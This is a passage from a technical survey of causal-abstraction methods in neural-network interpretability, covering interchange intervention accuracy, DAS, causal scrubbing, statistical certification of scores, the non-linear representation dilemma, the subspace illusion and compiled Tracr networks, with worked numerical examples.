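In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues compare DAS on several open language models with swapping a position's whole activation vector and with learning which individual neurons to swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two later entries to the same benchmark, both from a team that extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

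| Variable | Whole vector | Selected neurons | DAS | Better of the later entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 100 (77) | 100 (86) | 100 (94) | 100 (95) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 68 (46) | 73 (66) | 91 (77) | 94 (81) |
| Continent of a city | 62 (53) | 80 (68) | 83 (75) | 89 (84) |
| Language of a city | 57 (47) | 64 (58) | 70 (63) | 79 (72) |
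| Country of a city | 53 (47) | 59 (53) | 64 (58) | 79 (70) |
| Carry in addition | 45 (35) | 58 (47) | 65 (54) | 65 (53) |

The 100% score for the answer's letter is expected. The output depends only on the last position after the final layer, so replacing everything there must transfer the source's answer. The answer's position is a harder test, since some pairs change both the order of the options and the letters that label them. If the source's answer is in second place, the swap should make the model output whatever letter the base has in second place. Swapping the whole vector tends to bring along the source's letter too.

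The questions about cities are difficult for a similar reason. Half of the base prompts ask about an attribute other than the one the researcher swaps. For example, putting Japan's country value into a prompt about Paris should change the answer to "which country?" but not the answer to "which language?" Even the best entry fails about a fifth of the tests for country and language.

Results for the carry are poor. Mueller and colleagues describe the evidence in Llama as faint, and in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, DAS reached only 35%, which they regard as chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate. A low IIA could mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the search failed to find the right coordinates.

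Mueller and colleagues also tried features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Choosing among these features generally worked no better than choosing among neurons.

Arad and colleagues are cautious about the later entries' gains because a sufficiently flexible map can learn to compute the variable on its own. They want more controls to show that the language model uses what the map finds.

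*MIB* uses squared error instead of IIA for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to". Researchers usually measure the logit of the right answer (Anna, the indirect object) minus the logit of the wrong one (Tom, the subject). *MIB* tests the hypothesis that four attention heads in GPT-2 small carry two signals, which name is the subject and where it appears in the sentence, and that the logit difference depends linearly on both. Squared error suits this hypothesis because it predicts a number. With DAS, the error was 2.20 for the position signal and 2.08 for the name signal, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping the outputs of whole heads.

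### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead replaces activations only where the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

In the adding network, for example, the correct hypothesis is that the middle layer holds a + b. If the input is (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing may replace this sum with its value on (2, 1, 7), since a + b is 3 for both, and the output stays at 6. The wrong hypothesis, that the middle layer holds b + c, permits a replacement from (4, 5, 0), since b + c is 5 for both inputs. But the middle layer's value on (4, 5, 0) is a + b, which is 9, so the output becomes 12 and the hypothesis fails.

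With a larger network, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value, then repeats this for whatever feeds into it. Components that supposedly don't matter receive activations from an input chosen entirely at random. A single run can therefore combine many inputs, up to 51 in one Redwood Research experiment, whereas the interchange tests above combine two. Redwood Research prefers these replacements to zeros or averages because they keep the usual spread of each component's activations and remove only its connection to the current input.

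That experiment used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Redwood Research set the original network's performance at 100% and performance with shuffled labels at 0%. The hypothesis recovered 88% when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% with details of the third, and 72% with both. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so they can fail in more ways.

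The second experiment was on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. A simple account of how they work in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and adding more pathways for information.

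In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis determines which replacements are allowed, so a vague hypothesis can pass too easily. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important allows no real replacements, so it recovers 100% of the original performance but explains nothing. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. And because it averages performance over many runs, replacements that improve performance can cancel out those that reduce it.

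In a later comment on the post, one of its authors described its main contribution as negative results, which persuaded the team to give up interpretability research. The author thinks few others adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which the author believes they deserve. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy models, and that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it.

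### The score as an estimate

An IIA from a few hundred swaps is an estimate of the IIA over all the swaps that the researcher could have drawn. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it like an opinion poll. The researcher first declares the population, which means a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and then reports a margin of error. For a number of tests n that the researcher fixes in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of

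$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

The margin is 0.019 for 5,000 tests and 0.19 for 50, the number of questions in each of *MIB*'s multiple-choice test sets. If each question supplied one independent test, the difference between 91% and 94% in the table would be well within the larger margin.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop once the results look good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak, so the ordinary margin is too narrow. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals, one after each test, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The researcher can then stop at any point. One simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, with less for later ones. The margin after 5,000 tests is then 0.046 instead of 0.019.

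A second construction is based on betting and is usually much cheaper. Let Z be 1 when the models disagree on a test and 0 when they agree. For each candidate disagreement rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that m is wrong. After n tests the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Z_t - m)\big)$$

where the stake λ lies between −½ and ½ and may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. Asiaee therefore rules out every m for which it does.

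If the two models never disagree, a gambler who bets the maximum against a disagreement rate of 10% gains 5% on every test and has more than 20 times the starting money after 62 tests. Asiaee's gambler bets nothing at first and so needs slightly longer. When Asiaee compared a network with an identical copy, this method needed 64 tests to certify an IIA of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 889.

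A researcher may also want to test mostly swaps that look likely to fail, which would normally bias the score downwards. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result. If a swap is twice as likely under the adaptive sampling as under the declared distribution, its result gets a weight of one half. Drawing a fixed share of the swaps from the declared distribution limits the weights. With a share of 70%, no weight exceeds 1.43.

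Using a sampler that learned from earlier failures helped little, if at all. In one setting, this adaptive sampler needed a median of 118 tests to show that the IIA was below 0.70, while ordinary random sampling needed 88, although the adaptive sampler was faster in three of the five matched runs. To certify that a score of about 0.92 was at least 0.90, the adaptive sampler needed a median of 3,800 tests and random sampling needed 1,217.

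### Swap strength on MNIST

Asiaee's main experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with over 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units. Asiaee simplified this layer in several ways, then took pairs of images and swapped a random selection of the remaining units in both models. The probability of swapping any given unit was either 0.5 or 0.1. These are the scores with 256 units kept:

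| How the layer was simplified | IIA at 0.5 | IIA at 0.1 | Tests to certify 0.90 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
| Merge units with learned linear formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |

The same variance-based pruning scored 0.689 or 0.990, depending only on how many units each test swapped. At the stronger setting, no simplification that removed any units could be certified at 0.90. A fourth method, which set the removed units to zero, scored 0.105, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

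At a swap probability of 0.5, about 128 of the 256 units come from the source image, so the layer mixes two digits about equally. Such a mixture may have no clear answer, and a small difference between the models can change the prediction. At 0.1, only about 26 units change and the base image usually still dominates. This milder test is closer to normal operation but easier for the simplified model to pass.

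The setting can affect which method looks better. With 128 units kept, merging scores 0.956 and variance-based pruning 0.917 at the milder setting. At the stronger setting they score 0.483 and 0.493, a difference too small to show which is better. Testing two methods on the same swaps makes small differences easier to detect, because much of the random variation cancels. In one such comparison at the stronger setting, merging to 256 units led random selection by 0.033. This is more than the betting margin of 0.016 but less than the Hoeffding margin of 0.067, so the lead is confirmed only with the betting margin.

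The choice of score also matters, at least for strong swaps. At a probability of 0.5, fidelity in one comparison was 0.674 when measured by counting matching answers and 0.578 when measured by a KL divergence capped to stay between 0 and 1. The two intervals did not overlap. At probabilities up to 0.2, Asiaee found no detectable difference between the scores.

### Circuits in GPT-2 small

Asiaee also applied the method to sets of attention heads that other researchers had identified as important for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Each test runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores the chosen heads' activations from a run on the clean version, and measures how much of the lost logit difference comes back, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

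Sets of 3 to 13 heads had an average recovery of between 0.959 and 0.972. With betting, Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 0.95 for all 13 heads after 357 tests, and for 3 heads after 840. The extra ten heads add very little by this measure. But the measure shows only that restoring these heads is enough to bring the behaviour back while the rest of the model keeps running, not whether the heads would produce it on their own. Since the score can't go above 1, it also hides cases where the patched model favours the right name more strongly than the original did.

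### Limits of a certificate

A certificate covers the average over the declared swaps, so it can miss rare failures. If one swap in a thousand fails, 64 tests will find no failure 94% of the time. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong, which would at least reveal a drop like the one from 0.990 to 0.689.

The guarantee also depends on the researcher having chosen the claim before seeing the results. Someone who tests a hundred circuits and certifies the best has had a hundred chances to be lucky, so they should allow each circuit only a hundredth of the total risk of error. Similarly, a researcher who has used DAS to fit a rotation to one set of pairs needs a fresh set to certify it.

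More tests make the score more precise, but they don't show that the simplified model has the right causal structure. Asiaee calls the first problem estimation and the second identification, and claims to address only estimation. A contrived alignment map that scores 0.99 will receive a certificate as quickly as a genuine one.

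## Can a perfect score be meaningless?

A flexible alignment map can produce a perfect IIA that gives no information about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers all interchange interventions, including nested ones, in which the source run itself contains a swap.

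Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects run almost any program, because an object's states can always be paired with the program's. A common answer was that the object's parts must also stand in the same causal relations as the program's variables. In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind, since causal abstraction already requires those relations to match.

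### A map that contains the answers

In the adding network from the first section, no map can rescue the wrong explanation, because the middle layer doesn't determine b + c. But suppose we add a third neuron to that layer, which stores a and has an outgoing weight of zero. The outputs stay the same, and the middle layer now determines all three digits. That is enough for the proof's construction to work:

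1. Give each of the 1,000 inputs a code number, and choose new coordinates that each hold the whole code. The base (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123, 123), and the source (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457, 457).
2. Assign the first coordinate to the variable b + c. Swapping it gives (457, 123, 123), which no input produces.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer from this mixed code. The source's b + c is 12 and the base's a is 1, so the answer is 13.
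4. Define the way back from the new coordinates so that this mixed code turns into some unused state of the middle layer from which the network outputs 13.

After we repeat the last two steps for all 999,000 mixed codes, every swap matches. We can always add another entry to the map, because infinitely many states of the layer lead to each output. The map is in effect a table of the right answers, and the network only has to output the answer listed there. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

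### The five assumptions

- One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and digital images, but not for inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that clearly lead to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Its layers must accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one neuron for each variable and at least one to spare in every layer.
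- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is doubtful for networks in general because ReLU or a narrow layer can discard information. The original adding network breaks this assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one, if the transformer computes with exact real numbers. They don't prove this for trained transformers. For the small network in their main experiment, they compared the activations for 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

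The third assumption can fail in language models, because a model with a huge vocabulary may have tokens that no activations would make the most likely. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so the number of unused states is finite, though still more than enough for a task as small as adding three digits.

A large language model probably comes close to meeting all five assumptions on tasks it can do, so these doubts give little reason to dismiss the theorem. The theorem's more important limitation is that it proves only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could find the map by training on a limited number of swaps, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

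### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of map: the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are; linear maps, as in ordinary DAS; and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but can be run backwards exactly.

On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps showed the familiar pattern of good scores in the first layer and poor ones in the third. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the two equalities. On a network with random weights, the most complex non-linear maps scored above 80%, while guessing would give about 50%.

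One algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, still scored near 50% with all three kinds of map. When the non-linear map was trained on 1.28 million examples, it could not exceed 55% even on those examples, but when it was trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was large enough to memorise a thousand cases but too small to represent the complicated function described in their proof.

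They then tested the IOI task on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA. "Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" is the start of an ABBA sentence. Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights, only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The maps also aligned the algorithm, with lower accuracy, to the two smaller trained models, which had not learned the task.

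A model that fails the task can get a perfect score because IIA covers only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map determines which activations the later layers receive. The commuting condition also covers unaltered runs, so such a model is not a true abstraction of the algorithm. Checking the model's accuracy first would exclude it.

Snapshots of the largest model during training show how the result depends on the map. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify that intuition formally.

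An accuracy check would not help with Sutter and colleagues' most worrying experiment, because the networks in it solve the task almost perfectly. The input is three pairs of objects, and P, Q and R stand for whether the objects in the first, second and third pair are equal. The answer is yes if (P and Q) or (Q and R) holds, which is logically the same as Q and (P or R). One algorithm stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other stores Q and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network specifically to follow the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to follow the second algorithm.

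| Algorithm the network was trained to follow | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores "P and Q" and "Q and R" | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| Stores Q and "P or R" | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

Here the right answer was known in advance. Linear maps found it, and non-linear maps could not tell it from the wrong one.

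Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any variable the network stores non-linearly, but allowing more flexible maps may produce a high score for an algorithm the network doesn't follow. Researchers have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

### Allowing only linear maps

Most research on language models already assumes that their variables are stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a causal variable stored non-linearly, but they describe smaller recurrent networks that do store variables this way. These networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, use a vector's direction to encode the symbol and its magnitude to encode the symbol's position.

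Nor does linearity exclude every contrived match. In the adding network with the idle third neuron, the middle layer holds

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad h_3 = a,$$

and the output is h1 + h2. Now choose the new coordinates

$$z_1 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 = b + c, \qquad z_2 = h_3 = a, \qquad z_3 = h_2 = c.$$

In these coordinates the output is z1 + z2, so swapping z1 has the effect that the wrong explanation predicts. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the network now outputs 12 + 1 = 13. The linear map achieves an IIA of 100% without a table of answers.

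DAS uses only rotations, and this map is not a rotation. But if the idle neuron stores 10a instead of a, swapping a single rotated coordinate brings the output within 0.1 of the predicted value for every pair of inputs, so the match is perfect after rounding. Linear maps are much safer than non-linear ones, judging by the experiments with known algorithms, but a perfect score with a linear map can still be misleading.

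### Fixing the map in advance

A map chosen before the test can't be fitted to the algorithm, but a good one is hard to choose. The identity map worked for the networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to keep particular variables in particular neurons, but ordinary training rarely produces such an arrangement. Comparing a network with a pruned version of itself is easier, because the choice of which units to keep can also determine the map.

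A researcher could instead get the coordinates from a method that doesn't use the algorithm, such as a sparse autoencoder, and then keep them fixed. Such a method may identify only the blocks of coordinates, not the individual coordinates within each block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that this is often enough. Suppose each block corresponds to one variable of the simplified model, and interventions always set whole blocks. Then any invertible change within the blocks preserves every constructive abstraction built on them. Rearranging the coordinates does too, provided the researcher keeps track of where each block ends up. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

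Their example of a harmful change starts with two yes-or-no variables, x1 and x2. It keeps x2 but replaces x1 with a variable y that records whether x1 and x2 differ. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying x2 into y, so a hard intervention has become one that depends on another variable. Recovering x1 also requires both new coordinates, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

This result limits how much a researcher has to fix, but it doesn't show which blocks are right. Choosing the blocks with the best IIA would again fit the map to the algorithm.

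### Testing on new inputs

A table of answers should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues always tested their maps on new examples, but in the main IOI experiment the new sentences could reuse names from the training sentences. When they tested the 410-million-weight model on entirely new names, the non-linear map no longer worked for the untrained version. For the trained version it still scored 100%, and a linear map also did reasonably well.

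Testing on new names therefore revealed a false match that testing on new sentences had missed. New inputs were less effective in other tasks. In the equality task, every object is a fresh random vector, yet non-linear maps scored above 80% on a random network. The task with P, Q and R also used new objects for testing, and both algorithms passed. New inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but a flexible map may instead learn a general rule for producing the right answers, in which case it will pass.

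Geiger and colleagues want to make this test more demanding by using new kinds of input. If we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by saying that the child represents sameness, we should expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. If the child can't, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the supposed variable represented sameness only within a limited domain.

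### Comparing with a random network

Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed through its own computation. One remedy is to train the same probe on a control task and see how well it does there. Similarly, researchers can train an alignment map on a network with random weights and compare the scores.

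This comparison works when the random network scores poorly. With the eight-layer map on Pythia, however, the random network scores 100%, so the trained one cannot do better. The two small trained models scored below their untrained versions. That makes sense if random layers preserve most of the information in the input while training discards some of it, because a flexible map can use whatever information remains.

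The comparison also can't distinguish between two algorithms. For both algorithms in the task with P, Q and R, non-linear maps often scored above 0.8 on random networks and even higher on trained ones.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing the family of probes in advance. The family should stay the same under any affine change of coordinates (a linear map followed by a shift), because such a change doesn't alter the structure the probe is supposed to find. The same rule could be applied to alignment maps. But the family of all invertible functions also satisfies it, so the rule would need to be combined with a limit on complexity.

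### Variables that the network itself uses

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still count any causal abstraction as an implementation of the algorithm, however contrived the map. Their reason is that the map provides control, since for each variable in the algorithm, some change to the network has the predicted effect. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for such changes. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. In their view, an explanation that extends to new inputs needs variables native to how the network works.

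They add that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps very hard to learn, even with reversible networks of many layers. That was true only for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. The maps for the other algorithms could be learned, so difficulty of learning is not a reliable safeguard.

Their essay doesn't offer a test for whether a variable is native. Linearity is one clue, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations and so can pick up a linear variable in one step. Another clue is whether a swap puts the network into a state it might have reached by itself.

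Many swaps put a network in a state it does not normally reach. For example, if its normal states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods produce such states, including a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). To reduce this problem, they penalise a map when its swapped states are far from the average of normal states that have the same values of the algorithm's variables.

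In a small artificial task, training on this penalty alone reduced the average departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Maps with smaller departures also tended to do better on groups of classes they had not been trained on. This is some evidence for the link between natural states and generalisation, though only from a simple setting.

But a contrived map can pass this test too. In the adding example, the mixed code (457, 123, 123) must produce the output 13. The table could send it to a state right next to the one that the input (1, 5, 7) produces, where a is 1 and b + c is 12. That state looks normal, even though the map is still a table of answers.

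### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping along a single direction can mislead in a different way. Their example is a network that returns its input, a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

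With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between the first two neurons' axes. The states differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the swap adds half of this to each of the first two, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third neuron. The experiment seems to locate x in the first two neurons, although neither plays a part in the network's normal calculation. The swap copies information from the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which is normally inactive.

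Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then swapping only the part that does. In this example, that part is the second neuron, which is zero on both inputs, so the effect vanishes. This shows that the original effect was an illusion. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would have been evidence that the direction was genuine.

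The problem also occurs in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a direction that Makelov and colleagues found in one of GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers. Swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference on the IOI task by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire output increased the difference by 8%. Such a mismatch is a warning sign that a direction is misleading, but it doesn't prove it, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than swapping everything at the same place. The size of the change to the hidden state doesn't reliably identify a misleading swap either. In the three-neuron example, the misleading swap moves the hidden state only half the distance between the two normal states.

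Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argue that the illusion may result from particular ways of evaluating directions, and that whether an effect counts as an illusion depends on how causality is defined. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to control the network, since swapping along the direction changes the output from 1 to 5. But it doesn't support the claim that the network normally uses the direction, because the second neuron is zero on every input.

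Relying on a normally inactive pathway is risky even for control. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an edit moves an input from class B to class A by activating a unit that is inactive on all normal inputs. The edit works as intended while a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above that, the edited network outputs class C, which the unedited network does only when the signal is at least 1. An engineer who had tested the edit only with weak signals would not have expected the switch to class C.

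### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a given network and a given algorithm can be aligned in more than one way. A perfect score for one candidate therefore doesn't show that the others are wrong.

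For example, in the adding network with the idle neuron, both orders of addition score 100% in the middle layer, although they contradict each other as accounts of how the network adds. Their predictions about interventions are both correct because they refer to different changes. For the input (1, 2, 3), setting a + b to zero means writing 0 into the first neuron, which gives an output of 3. Setting b + c to zero means writing −2 into the same neuron, which gives an output of 1.

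If control is all that matters, there is no need to choose between the explanations, and Geiger and colleagues take much this view of the theorem. For cases where a choice is needed, they suggest that simpler algorithms are more likely to predict behaviour on new inputs. That doesn't help here because the two orders of addition are equally simple.

Removing the idle neuron helps because the account that starts with b + c then fails, while the network still adds correctly and the account that starts with a + b still passes every test. Trained networks rarely have completely idle neurons, so a researcher would have to look for directions that have no effect on the later layers, as Makelov and colleagues do, and repeat the swaps with those directions removed.

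## Does a network built from a program share the program's causal structure?

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right algorithm in advance, so there is nothing to check a high score against. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the algorithm first and building a network that carries it out.

### RASP and Tracr

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Weiss and colleagues introduced it in 2021. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

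RASP programs have two types of variable. A sequence holds one value for each position in the input, and a selector is a table that marks which positions each position should look at. For the input "hello", the built-in sequences are *tokens*, which is h, e, l, l, o, and *indices*, which is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. RASP programs also have two kinds of instruction. An elementwise operation applies a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. In this operation, "select" creates a selector, and "aggregate" averages a sequence over the positions that the selector marks.

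Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, with a node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each sequence can contain. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It turns each node into a feed-forward block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
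5. It gives each sequence its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

### One program, step by step

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. Its first line creates a variable *is_x*, which is 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages *is_x* over the selected positions and stores the result as *frac_prevs*.

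The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the encoded input, one holds *is_x*, and one holds *frac_prevs*. The first feed-forward layer computes *is_x*, and the second attention layer computes *frac_prevs*. The first attention layer and the second feed-forward layer do nothing and are there only because the two types of layer must alternate.

In the next example, the base is "x a c x", the source is "a x c a", and we swap *is_x* only at the first position.

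| | *is_x* (first feed-forward layer) | *frac_prevs* (second attention layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Base: x a c x | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Source: a x c a | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| Base, with the source's first *is_x* | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |

The program and the network both return the last row. No input produces this state, because the first position still holds the token x but its *is_x* is 0. This mismatch doesn't affect the second attention layer, because the values it averages come only from the *is_x* dimension. No other layer writes to that dimension, so overwriting it has the same effect as overwriting the variable in the program. The same argument applies to any compiled program. A selector has no dimensions of its own, but we can treat it as part of the rule that computes the averaged sequence. The state map then reads each sequence from its reserved dimensions,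 and because those dimensions don't overlap, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The network can differ from the program in two small ways. Its attention weights come from a smooth function that only approximates equal shares, which introduces a tiny numerical error. Some feed-forward blocks also round their input to the nearest value on the list from step 2, so the network and the program may give different results if an experimenter sets a variable to a value that isn't on the list.

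The example also shows why it matters where one intervenes. After the first feed-forward layer, the network stores whether a token is x in two places, the input encoding and *is_x*. A probe could read this information from either, but at that point only a change to *is_x* affects the output.

### Why compiled networks are unrealistic

Variables in trained networks probably overlap (superposition) instead of having their own dimensions. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. RASP's attention patterns are all-or-nothing, and RASP cannot express the small adjustments to probabilities that many parts of a language model seem to make.

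*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled networks as test cases for interpretability methods. Thurnherr and Scheurer think a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, but a method that works on compiled ones may not work on trained ones, so the collection is suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled networks a minimum requirement.

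Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalised any change in the network's final output or in each layer's output. The x-counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the originals stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compressed network seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network had used a separate dimension for every possible position.

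The compressed network may still follow the program, since a state map can translate a variable stored as a quantity as easily as one stored as a set of switches. Lindner and colleagues compared activations but did not test swaps, so their experiment doesn't settle whether it does. But the compiler's labels no longer reliably show where the variable is, so the network has lost the guarantee that made it useful.

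### Training a network to match under swaps

Another approach is to let training choose the weights and make the match part of the training objective. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. The researcher decides in advance which neurons should hold each of the algorithm's variables. Training then performs swaps on both models and adjusts the network to reduce

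$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(H(b,s),\,L(b,s)\big)$$

where H(b, s) and L(b, s) are again the two models' outputs after the swap. If this sum is zero over all pairs for each of the algorithm's variables, every swap matches and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their example is a network that answers yes when both inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. It has two hidden neurons and answers yes if their values add up to more than 1.

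| Input (x1, x2) | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four outputs are correct. The algorithm stores x1 in the first neuron and x2 in the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs yes. But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it outputs no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

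A single training update fixes all six. It raises the weight from x1 to the first neuron from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight from x2 to the second from 0.50 to about 0.55, and slightly changes the output layer. The answers on unaltered inputs stay the same. The loss is still above zero after the update, so zero loss is sufficient for a match but not necessary.

### Components outside the circuit

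Interchange intervention training swaps only the components that the researcher has assigned to a variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that the remaining components can therefore do anything that doesn't change the results of those swaps. Their example is a network that should compute 3x + 2. In a variant of it, component A holds 3x and is supposed to do all the computation that depends on x. But the network also has components B and C, which hold x and −x and cancel in the output, A + B + C + 2.

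B and C cancel, so the network's output is always correct. Swapping A also gives the correct output: with a base of 1 and a source of 4, it is 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14. But if we swap B, which should have no effect, the output changes from 5 to 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8.

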